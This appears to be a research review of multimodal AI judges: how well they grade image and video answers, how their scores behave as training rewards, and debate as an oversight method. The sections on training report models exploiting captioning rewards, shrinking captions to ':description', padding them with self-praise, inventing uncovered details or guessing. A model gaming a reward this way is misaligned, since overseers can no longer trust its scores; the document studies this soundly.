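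Nobody checked the benchmark against human grades. Liu and Zhang assume it is the most reliable because the agents had reference answers, but its scores also depend heavily on the discussion. For GPT-4o mini's answers to questions about the order of events, the average score was 3.93 from GPT-3.5 and 2.40 from the discussion, although both used the same references. The lower score may be more accurate or just harsher, and only people who had watched the videos could tell which.

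GPT-4o also took part in the discussion, without the video, so its high agreement as a video judge may come partly from comparing a model with itself. The study is good evidence that some video models are poor judges, since a judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 is of little use whatever the benchmark. It is much weaker evidence that reading a reference is better than receiving the video, because the judges differed in both their inputs and their models.

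GPT-4o's average agreement with the benchmark fell from 0.41 to about 0.23 when it also received reviews from weaker video judges. Choosing the reviewers by their past agreement in each category raised it only to about 0.30. GPT-4o still had the video in both cases, so the written reviews seem to have made its verdicts worse.

### Comparisons with newer judges

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given one current model the same answers to grade with the image, with a description and with neither. Zou and colleagues tested newer judges on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, but did not test them with a description.

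*G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with a slightly older judge. GPT-4o graded the same image captions using human reference captions, the image or both. On one set of expert ratings, its Kendall correlation with people was 0.604 with the references, 0.615 with the image and 0.605 with both. Good references were therefore about as useful as the image. But the dataset has five human captions for each picture, which may cover most of what a short caption would probably mention. A 500-word description would be a harder test.

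*VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared text judges that read detailed video descriptions with judges that received the video. The results were mixed for judges of similar size, although the paper concludes that video input is crucial. The first two columns of results below are rank correlations with target ratings, and the last is how often the judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one.

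| Judge | Received | First rating set | Second rating set | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | description | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | video | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | description | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | video | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | video | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The 4-billion-parameter text judge beat the 3-billion-parameter video judge on every measure, and the 8-billion-parameter text judge beat its video counterpart on long videos. The largest video judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did better than all of these, but the study had no text judge larger than 14 billion parameters to compare it with. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also wrote the descriptions, so the small text judges relied on the output of a much stronger model. This may be a sensible way to use a small judge, although Waheed and colleagues point out that the total cost should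 include writing the descriptions.

The two rating sets are also largely synthetic. A model wrote answers to match target ratings from 1 to 4, with the original reference answer as the 5, and a second model checked that each answer matched its rating. High correlations therefore show that a judge can recognise answers written to be worse, which may be easier than catching the mistakes video models make on their own.

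## Judges that receive the image and make little use of it

Published tests suggest that showing the judge the image helps less than one might hope when a reference leaves out a detail. Judges misread images and accept false claims in a well-written answer even when they can see that the claims are false. Newer judges catch more errors, but the errors of newer models are also harder to catch. One promising approach is to have the judge check the answer's claims against the image before it gives a verdict.

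### What the image adds to accuracy

Zou and colleagues measure how much a judge uses the image when it chooses the better of two answers. A judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with people, and its image reliance score is its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. On the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, all six judges scored below 3 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B was one point more accurate without the image. On VL-RewardBench, which contains 1,247 pairs selected because several smaller models got them wrong, the scores ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points.

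A low grounding score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge ignores the image, since the wording of the answers often shows which one people prefer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) argue in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that such comparisons have another problem, because a judge may react more to the lack of an image than to what an image shows. Four commercial judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was an unrelated picture.

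### A preference for the more informative answer

To find out what drove the verdicts, Zou and colleagues looked at pairs in which the wording points to the wrong answer. They call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, for example by adding facts or explanations. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair was more informative without seeing the image. People agreed with it on 91 of 100 pairs from one benchmark and 94 of 100 from the other.

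In about two-thirds of Chen and colleagues' pairs, people preferred the more informative answer. In the rest they preferred the less informative one, presumably because the other contained a mistake. Informativeness bias is the difference between a judge's accuracy on these two groups.

| Judge | Accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer | Accuracy when they preferred the less informative one | Bias |
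|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

The paper reports a bias of over 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and over 50 for the other judges, but its appendix gives lower figures for LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-4.

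GPT-4o's 26.3% accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer is much worse than guessing. It chose the more informative answer in 85% of pairs where people preferred it and in 74% of pairs where they didn't, so its choice depended little on which answer was better. Its overall accuracy of 66.5% depends on people usually preferring the more informative answer. If they did so only half the time, its accuracy would be about 56%.

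Length explains only part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers without adding information, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59 to 45 points.

Errors in the human labels could also inflate the bias. If 10% of the preferences were wrong at random, about 23% of the pairs in which people seemed to prefer the less informative answer would be mislabelled, compared with 4% of the others. Even a perfect judge would then have a bias of about 19 points. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors and corrected them by hand before testing, so the real effect is probably smaller, and even 19 points could not explain a bias of 59.

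The judges made some use of the image. It helped them more when the more informative answer was wrong, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. But they often failed to apply what they could see. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer said that the name wasn't visible, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show a name.

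In an even clearer case, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) took a calculation question that required numbers from its image and replaced the image with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated, treated this as unimportant, and graded the answer on its internal consistency.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, a method in which the judge writes its own reference based on the answers. The judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions into one text, and compares the original answers with that text. In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to a commercial airliner and notes that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.

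They compared BIRCH with a simpler method, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses its own answer as the reference. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Overall accuracy | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
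| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

When the judge used its own answer as the reference, it rejected another answer for correctly describing a sign's position, which the reference didn't mention. When Zou and colleagues gave it a caption it had written, the judge accepted the invented park name because the caption didn't mention whether the name was visible. The judge had the image both times, but it made the same two errors that a text-only judge makes on unmentioned claims.

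BIRCH avoids much of this because its reference covers whatever the answers claim, so coverage in the earlier formula is close to 1. The weak point is now the correction step, since any mistake the judge makes there goes into the reference. In one case, the judge failed to correct "5.2 million" to "5,200 million" and then graded with the wrong figure.

Across eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by about 2.6 to 9.8 points, with larger gains for judges that were better at reading images. In a test with one judge, it roughly doubled grading time, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer.

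### Seeing an error and not acting on it

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, by researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the company Krafton, measures how often a judge fails to use what it has correctly seen. The researchers changed a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour or a count, and left the reasoning intact. When a judge failed to prefer the correct version, they asked it about the image directly. They counted a wrong reply as a misreading of the image, and concluded from a correct one that the judge had seen the relevant detail but hadn't used it.

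| Judge | Misread the image | Read it correctly but misjudged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Reading every image correctly would therefore have prevented fewer than half of the errors by Qwen and Flex-Judge. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a lucky guess on the direct question counts as reading the image correctly. Both models are small, and the share may differ for larger ones.

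The judges recognised the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the altered answer contained bad reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. A test that mixes both kinds of mistake can therefore make a judge look better at checking images than it is.

The researchers trained Perception-Judge, their version of Flex-Judge, on about 3,000 examples to rank correct answers first, answers with a visual error second, and answers with both visual and reasoning errors last. The improvement in the table is large, but the test uses the same kind of artificial error as the training.

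On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the training raised the correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.466. A separate comparison suggests that much of this gain had little to do with visual errors. Training on ordinary preference data raised the correlation to 0.454, and using the altered answers with the same type of reward raised it to 0.458. Rewarding the judge for ranking all three answers correctly raised it to 0.476.

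A judge can also use the image more than a test suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban gave judges a piece of reasoning with one false visual claim, then edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that relies on the image should then change its verdict. Llama 3.2 Vision never did on 22 science questions. But with the unedited images, it scored the correct reasoning above the false version all 22 times, so it was clearly using them. It may have missed the edits, or its scores may have changed without crossing the pass threshold. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend always reporting both results.

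### Judges with both the image and a reference

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested whether four newer judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) notice when an output gets worse. The benchmark has over 4,000 altered outputs of 40 kinds, more than half of which are generated images. The rest are answers about images, with changes such as adding a statue to a park or turning a kimono into a sari. People classed 1,253 of the changes to these answers as harmful and 473, such as paraphrases, as changes that shouldn't affect the score.

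The judges always received the image. They scored one output, chose between the original and the altered version, or scored the altered version with the original as a reference. The table shows the share of harmful changes they missed, from the best to the worst combination of judge and prompt.

| Way of judging | Answers about images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one output | 25% to 48% | 32% to 56% |
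| Choosing between two | 12% to 23% | 18% to 36% |
| Scoring with a reference | 15% to 22% | 22% to 30% |

The failure rates above 50% that the paper highlights occurred only for generated images. The rows are hard to compare because the definition of a miss changes with the judging method. A miss is an unchanged score when the judge scores one output, a failure to choose the original when it compares two, and full marks for the altered version when it has a reference.

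The result with a reference is most relevant to text-only judging. Each altered answer was a near copy of the reference, so the judge could have found the change by comparing the two texts. It also had the image, but it still gave full marks to 15% to 22% of the harmful versions. Some of these verdicts are defensible, because about a tenth of the harmful changes only removed a detail or made it vaguer, for example by calling a Tesla a vehicle. But the result suggests that even a complete reference doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a false claim.

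Ordinary answers don't copy the reference, which makes the comparison harder. When Khan and colleagues used a paraphrased reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%.

The judges also marked down harmless changes. With a reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks to only 17.3% of the harmless versions, barely more than the 15.1% of harmful ones. If anything below full marks counts as a flag, its sensitivity is about 85% and its specificity about 17%, so Youden's *J* is only 0.02, compared with 0.04 for Qwen. Some of the harmless versions may have had small faults that the annotators forgave. Even so, the miss rates may be low mostly because the judges rarely give full marks to anything that differs from the reference.

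No judges in the study received the reference without the image, so it cannot show how much the image helped. In a few cases, the judge's explanation identified the error but its score didn't change, which adds some evidence that judges don't always use the errors they detect in scoring. More reasoning time did not reliably improve the results.

### Finding false sentences in captions

The errors in these tests were deliberate, whereas *HalDec-Bench* tests judges on mistakes that captioning models made on their own. People labelled about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect, and judges rated how well each sentence matched its image. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a correct sentence gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, which would be 50% for a judge that guessed.

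| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions | Average, eight captioning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Llama 4 400B | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |

Judges were bad at finding their own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average but was close to guessing on its own captions. The other judges also struggled with those captions, so the mistakes may be hard to see. The evidence of self-preference is clearer for GPT-4o, which scored 58.2% on its own captions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.7% on them. Judges also did poorly on how many objects there are and which way they face.

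*HalDec-Bench* also supports the earlier argument that plausibility is a poor guide to truth. The researchers paired sentences with random images and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. It assigned higher probabilities to incorrect sentences than to correct ones.

Gemini 3 Pro's 75.8% on GPT-5's captions gives a rough idea of what the image can add. If the ratings of correct and incorrect sentences follow bell curves of equal width, and Gemini flags 10% of the correct sentences, it would catch about 39% of the incorrect ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a text-only judge would catch 10% if its reference didn't mention the details and plausibility didn't help. Despite this substantial gain, about four in five of Gemini's flags would still be wrong, because GPT-5 makes mistakes in only 6.5% of its sentences.

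Finding the exact words that are false is harder than rating a sentence. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on this task, and the best averaged 40.6% on a measure of overlap between the words it marked and the words that were false.

### Newer judges and newer errors

Newer judges do better on the same captions. GPT-5 averages 12 points higher than GPT-4o on *HalDec-Bench*. Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar improvement with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of their nine judges. With unedited images, it scored correct reasoning above a version with a visual error 87% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages are averages over four datasets, two of which have only 16 and 22 questions.

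Training a judge for the task may help as much as using a newer general model. In the same study, VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to check reasoning steps, reached 85%. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 67.6% for GPT-4o, and *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 93.1% for a specially trained judge. However, Li and colleagues found that reward models can learn to recognise bad answers from their wording. Testing the trained judge without the images would show how much of its score depends on them.

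The models that judges grade are improving too. On *HalDec-Bench*, GPT-4o scored 75.8% on captions from ShareGPT, an older captioning model, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same on captions from GPT-5. Better judges may therefore only be keeping pace with subtler errors, although better captioning models also make fewer errors.

People still seem to be better judges than models. *MJ1* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored between 70% and 76% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which also includes image editing. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a human score of over 90%.

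### Using the image for what the reference leaves out

Researchers can give a judge both a reference and the image. *ZINA* (2025) gives hallucination detectors a human caption as well as the image, because its researchers consider the image alone too unreliable.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) specifies what the judge should do with each. Its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists every point on which a caption contradicts the human reference, adds to it or leaves something out. It then checks the contradictions and additions against the image and labels each one verified, false or ambiguous. With the market stall, the long description would point the judge to the colour of the bicycle, and the judge would check the colour, the dog and the scale against the photograph. The judge can then label a true detail verified even if the reference omits it or gets it wrong.

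This procedure also turns grading into a series of direct questions. The KAIST and Krafton study suggests that judges often answer such questions correctly even when their verdicts are wrong. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of systems that assist visually impaired people, likewise found that judges diagnosed errors better when they explicitly extracted the visual evidence.

Asking the judge direct questions cannot help when it misreads the image. A current judge that looks at the photograph is probably more reliable on whether there is a dog or a scale in it than a reference that mentions neither. But a careful human description is probably still better evidence of how many oranges are on the table or which way the dog is facing.

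## Training a model on scores that come from a description

A judge that misses false details makes a benchmark score wrong, but when its scores are used as a training reward, the model changes to earn higher scores and may produce more of the false details that the judge can't detect. Researchers have repeatedly seen models exploit captioning rewards, mostly by writing much longer or much shorter captions. The evidence that this training also makes individual statements less accurate is weaker and partly contradictory.

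### How a grading error becomes a habit

Many recent systems use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Grading errors do harm when they differ between answers to the same prompt, as when a grader prefers longer answers. If the grader scores every answer one point too high, the extra point cancels out when the group's mean score is subtracted. Even a small difference can matter. If every answer in a group is correct but half of them get an extra 0.1 for something irrelevant, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that 0.1 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been right and half wrong.

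Suppose a grader's reference doesn't mention the dog or the metal scale at the market stall. It flags each unmentioned claim with probability *q* and deducts *d* points, and otherwise adds *b* points for the extra detail. Adding such a claim changes the expected reward by

(1 − *q*)*b* − *qd*

The reward is the same for the real dog and the invented scale. Training on it can therefore push the model to make more or fewer claims about things the description doesn't mention, but it can't teach the model to prefer the true ones.

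### Fact-RLHF

Sun and colleagues had this problem in 2023, even though their grader could see the image. They paid crowdworkers $3,000 for 10,000 choices between two answers, then used the choices to train a reward model, a version of LLaVA, to score the preferred answer higher.

The reward model agreed with the human choice on 65% of 500 held-out pairs, close to the 69% consistency of the human labellers. A model could score higher than 69%, though. If labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 69% agreement means each picks the better answer about 81% of the time. A reward model that always picked the better answer would then match about 81% of the labels, and one that matches 65% picks the better answer about 74% of the time. The held-out answers came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the 65% may not hold for the answers it learned to write later.

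In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and the model being trained exploited this by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues responded with Fact-RLHF, which gives the reward model extra text along with the image. For ordinary photographs, this text is five human captions. In the paper's illustration, a caption mentions "Mexican Fast Food", so the reward model can give 0 to an answer that says American. Fact-RLHF also penalizes long answers, and wrong answers to questions that have an answer key.

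| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| Fact-RLHF | 2.1 | 94.1 |

On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers against its own text-only answers. Ordinary training raised that score by seven points but not the MMHal-Bench score. A larger reward model didn't help either. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters accounted for most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench, and the MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8.

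The rise to 2.1 is encouraging but weak evidence that the captions helped. It is within the uncertainty of a 96-question test, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the two penalties. The length penalty alone could have raised the score, because a text-only judge has less to flag in a shorter answer.

Fact-RLHF gives its reward model captions along with the image, as a supplement to it. A more recent system, *VCap* (2026), explicitly tells its reward model to treat the image as the truth and the reference caption as auxiliary information. A reward model that sees the image can look for a scale that the captions don't mention, although it may fail to notice when the image has none.

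### VisionThink's reward for matching a key

Some recent rewards come from a model that never receives the image. In VisionThink, Yang and colleagues first give the model a low-resolution copy of the image, and the model either answers or requests the original. Its reward has three parts:

reward = accuracy + format − penalty

The text-only judge gives 1 for accuracy if the model's answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The model gets another 0.5 if it puts its reasoning, its answer and any request for the larger image in the required format. The 0.1 penalty depends on whether the model requested the larger image.

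If the question is what the woman at the stall is selling and the correct answer is "oranges", a model that answers "apples" earns no accuracy points. A model that answers "oranges" earns the same accuracy points whether it describes the stall correctly or reasons from a metal scale it invented. The reward for the reasoning depends on its format, not on whether it is true. Even a judge that made no errors, as in the 1,000-case user study, would not penalize the false reasoning.

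A lucky guess also earns full accuracy points. Yang and colleagues found that without a penalty, the model learned to request the larger image every time. When they deducted 0.1 from correct answers that used the larger image, the model learned never to request it. They explain that the model could sometimes guess correctly from a blurry image, and the penalty reinforced guessing. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores may have contributed, because when every answer is correct, the scores differ only by the 0.1 penalty.

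The solution is to make the penalty depend on how often the small image is enough. If fewer than 20% of the correct answers to a question came from the small image, the model is penalized for answering without requesting the larger one. Otherwise, it is penalized for making the request. On a hard question, a lucky guess in the right format now earns 1.4 and a correct answer after a request earns 1.5. Guessing no longer has an advantage over looking, but a lucky guess still earns far more than a wrong answer.

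Yang and colleagues observed both collapses in training. The claim that the reward also encourages false reasoning or false remarks is only a prediction. VisionThink scored 86.0 on POPE, compared with 86.7 for the model it started from, so there is no sign of a large increase in hallucination. But POPE's yes-or-no questions can't detect false remarks that accompany a correct answer.

### CapRL's reward for a useful caption

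Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, reward a caption if a language model can use it to answer questions about an image it hasn't seen. The procedure has four steps:

1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes five multiple-choice questions about each image. A smaller one tries to answer them with and without the image, and the researchers keep questions that it can usually answer only with the image.
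2. The model in training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes several captions for the image.
3. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads each caption and answers *N* questions drawn from the image's set, with the options in random order.
4. The caption's reward is the number of correct answers divided by *N*.

The first step filters out questions that the text-only model can answer without the caption, because they reward good and bad captions alike. Training on 20,000 examples with rejected questions gave results about one point worse than training on the same number with accepted ones.

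For the market stall, one question might be about the colour of the bicycle. A caption that described it as red would lead the text-only model to the wrong answer and lower the reward. An invented scale would lower the reward only if a question involved it, which will rarely happen because the questions are about what is in the image. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B misread the image when it wrote a question, a false caption could even earn a higher reward than an accurate one.

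The reward also encourages guessing. Suppose a question has four options and the captioning model thinks there is a probability *p* that the bicycle is red. If the caption says "red", the text-only model answers correctly with probability *p*. If the caption omits the colour, the text-only model has to guess and is right about a quarter of the time. Let *s* be the probability that a question asks about the colour. Stating it changes the expected number of correct answers by

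*s*(*p* − 0.25)

Stating the colour therefore raises the expected reward whenever *p* is above 25%, even if the statement is more likely to be false than true. A smaller *s* weakens the incentive but doesn't change the threshold. Asking more questions would increase both the loss from a mistake and the gain from a correct guess. To discourage guessing, the reward would have to penalize a false detail more than a missing one.

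### Captions that grew and captions that shrank

Xing and colleagues also trained captioning models on scores from two vision-language judges. With UnifiedReward as the judge, captions became shorter until the model wrote only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, captions became long and included repeated claims about their own quality. Exploitation is therefore not limited to text-only grading.

CapRL avoided both failures. It also raised the average score on Prism, a test in which a text-only model answers questions from captions, from 39.9 to 48.3, about the same as the score of the far larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But Prism has almost the same form as CapRL's reward, so the gain mainly shows that the training achieved its target. Prism also can't detect false details that its questions don't cover.

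CapRL's reward also favours length, since a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to a question. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video in *CapRL++* and found that over 30% of responses became so long that they were cut off. They added a length reward that starts to fall at 2,048 tokens (word pieces) and reaches zero at 3,072. This discourages very long captions, but it doesn't distinguish true details from false ones.

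Other rewards push towards shorter captions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, training on a single overall score quickly raised the reward while captions got shorter, especially when the judge had no reference. The researchers attribute this to short, cautious captions avoiding risky claims.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found that training could make captions either shorter or longer. Their reward combines accuracy against the image, coverage of a reference caption and writing quality. Without a length limit, average caption length fell from 131 to 81. An upper limit alone didn't help, so they also set a minimum of half the reference's length. When they removed the writing reward instead, average length rose to 375.

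The model could also earn reward without inventing anything. The full method counts a claim as accurate only if someone could point to it in the image. Without that rule, the model filled its caption for an image of three stone blocks with remarks about calm, balance and the beauty of nature. The judge had little basis for marking these remarks false, but the captions became less useful, and the share of questions that a text-only model could answer from them fell from 75.0% to 63.5%.

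### Whether the captions became less accurate

Researchers have compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B with captioning models trained from it on CapRL's reward, with mixed results.

| Measure | Researchers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of claims, nine datasets | Tang and colleagues | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| Factuality, HAT | Yang, Xing and colleagues | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Coverage, HAT | Yang, Xing and colleagues | 59.3 | 73.7 |
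| Questions answered from the caption, CaptionQA | Ye, Saveris and colleagues | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| Preference over other captions, CapArena | Ye, Saveris and colleagues | −34.0 | −50.6 |
| Preference over other captions, CapArena | Tang and colleagues | −6.9 | 17.6 |

The first row comes from *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which split captions into small claims and had a vision-language model check them against the image. *CCCaption* describes the fall as a significant increase in hallucination, but the fall is less than one point, and accuracy rose on two of the nine datasets. In the HAT results, factuality rose slightly and coverage rose much more.

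A longer caption can contain many more false statements even if its accuracy is similar. Ye, Saveris and colleagues found that CapRL's captions were about three times as long as the original model's. If a caption goes from 10 claims to 30, the number of false claims would rise from about 3 to 10 based on the accuracy figures from Tang and colleagues, or from about 2 to 6 based on the more favourable HAT figures. Repetition would reduce these numbers, but someone reading the longer caption would probably still see more false details.

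The CapArena results disagree on whether training made the captions better or worse overall. Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, and differences in the judge or the comparison captions could explain the disagreement. Ye, Saveris and colleagues attribute the fall in their test to excessive length and poor fluency, so the fall isn't evidence of hallucination.

The most direct evidence of exploitation is a training curve from Tang and colleagues, in which the reward kept rising late in training while caption accuracy fell markedly. They think the model had learned to answer the questions while inventing details that the questions didn't cover. The curve supports the claim that the model learned to answer the questions, but it doesn't show which details were false.

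The results for video are harder to interpret because the grading relies on reference captions. After training, captions mentioned 45.4% of the reference details on Dream-1K, up from 33.4%, but precision fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. Precision also fell by 10 to 11 points on both parts of CaReBench, another test. Yang, Xing and colleagues attribute this partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to true details that the references omit.

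### Rewarding accuracy as well

Tang and colleagues added a second reward, for which a vision-language model checks up to five claims from each caption against the image. They also used several models to write the questions, to cover more of the image. They tested each reward separately on two datasets, starting from Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Reward | Questions answered, ChartQA | Questions answered, OCRBench | Claims accurate, ChartQA | Claims accurate, OCRBench |
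|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 50.2 | 64.5 | 82.3 |
| Questions only | 74.6 | 47.9 | 65.8 | 81.9 |
| Accuracy only | 71.6 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 55.3 | 66.7 | 83.1 |

Training on questions alone made captions slightly more accurate on one dataset and slightly less accurate on the other, so the fall in the training curve may not be a general result. Training on accuracy alone produced the most accurate claims, but the captions contained answers to far fewer questions on OCRBench. Other teams observed the same shift toward saying less. The combined reward improved all four scores.

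The model that checked claims during training was also Qwen3-VL-2B, so it probably shares many of the captioning model's mistakes in reading images. If both models misread an image in the same way, the resulting false detail would still earn a reward. Another vision-language model produced the accuracy scores in the table, and it may share some of those mistakes.

People could test the explanation for the falling accuracy by checking captions of the training images from before and after training, and measuring the error rate separately for claims that a training question covers and claims that none does. If the explanation is right, the error rate should rise mainly among the claims that no question covers.

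## Debate before a judge who cannot see the image

When nobody has written a trustworthy description or answer key for an image, a text-only judge can learn about the image only from the models it is judging. A judge that reads one model's reasoning mostly repeats that model's mistakes. If two models disagree and argue, the judge can choose between conflicting accounts, and in one set of experiments this raised accuracy on disputed questions to about 60%. Judges have done much better in debates about hidden text, where a program confirms that quotations are genuine, a check the image debates lacked.

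### Reading one model's reasoning

Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, studied whether vision-language models answer better when they spend more computation on each question, for example by reasoning step by step. To test whether the written reasoning contains enough information to support an answer, they also had a language model answer the question from the reasoning alone, without the image or the correct answer. Five people did the same task for 50 questions each, drawn from five benchmarks that included HallusionBench.

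| Who answered | Had the image | Agreed with the vision-language model | Matched the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | yes | not applicable | 75.9% |
| Judge model | no | 94.3% | 76.4% |
| People | no | 86.2% | 69.5% |

The 94.3% agreement is a good result for the paper's purpose, because it means the reasoning usually explains the answer. But the same procedure would be a poor way to catch wrong answers. The vision-language model was wrong on 24.1% of the questions, and the judge disagreed with it on only 5.7%. Even if the model had been wrong every time the judge disagreed, the judge would still have accepted more than three-quarters of the model's errors.

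The judge corrected far fewer than that, at most about one in eight of the model's errors. It was only half a percentage point more accurate than the model, so its corrections outnumbered its new mistakes by 0.5% of questions. Corrections and new mistakes together can't exceed 5.7% of questions, so the judge corrected the answer on at most (5.7 + 0.5)/2 = 3.1% of them.

The people disagreed with the model more often, which made them less accurate because they had no other evidence to go on. By the same arithmetic, they corrected the model on at most 3.7% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on at least 6.4%.

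The judge inherits the model's errors because the reasoning is not independent evidence about the image. If the model mistakes the black bicycle at the market stall for a red one, its reasoning will mention a red bicycle, and the judge will answer "red". The judge can catch a faulty sum or a contradiction, but a misreading often causes neither, because the later steps build on it. Sammani and colleagues found that models pay most attention to the image early in their reasoning. When they removed the image from a model's memory after about 200 tokens, accuracy hardly changed. A mistake in the first few sentences can therefore affect all the later reasoning without making it less coherent.

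### Two models that disagree

Debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight in which two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) applied this method to questions about images, with debaters that could see the image and a judge that could not.

The study used four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two models debated a question only if they had answered it differently, and each defended its own answer. Over two rounds, they listed observations from the image, built arguments on them and responded to each other. The judge read the question, both answers, the transcript and a detailed description of the image from each debater. It was told to rate every observation for relevance, plausibility and credibility, keep those with top marks, and check that each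 one matched the description from the debater who made it.

The questions came from three datasets. MME has yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning, MathVista covers mathematics with figures and charts, and MMMU requires college-level knowledge. Adhikari and Lapata left out questions that needed a free-form answer. For comparison, they ran consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer while the judge asks it questions.

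| Model | Its own answers | After consultancy | After debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 points |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 points |

Each row covers the questions on which that model disagreed with one of the other three. The large gains in the upper rows mostly reflect how weak those models were, since a judge can improve on a weak model by often siding with its opponent. Beating the better debater is a harder test. Qwen was the most accurate model on all three datasets, and debate improved on its answers by 5.5 points. Adhikari and Lapata also report that results got worse when one debater was far more accurate than the other, as with Molmo-7B-O and Qwen on MME. But someone without correct answers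 to check against wouldn't know in advance which model to trust.

The gain is also smaller over a whole test, because the judge only changes answers to disputed questions. Judging by the published counts, a pair of models disagreed on about 38% of questions on average. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 points on disputed questions would add about two points overall.

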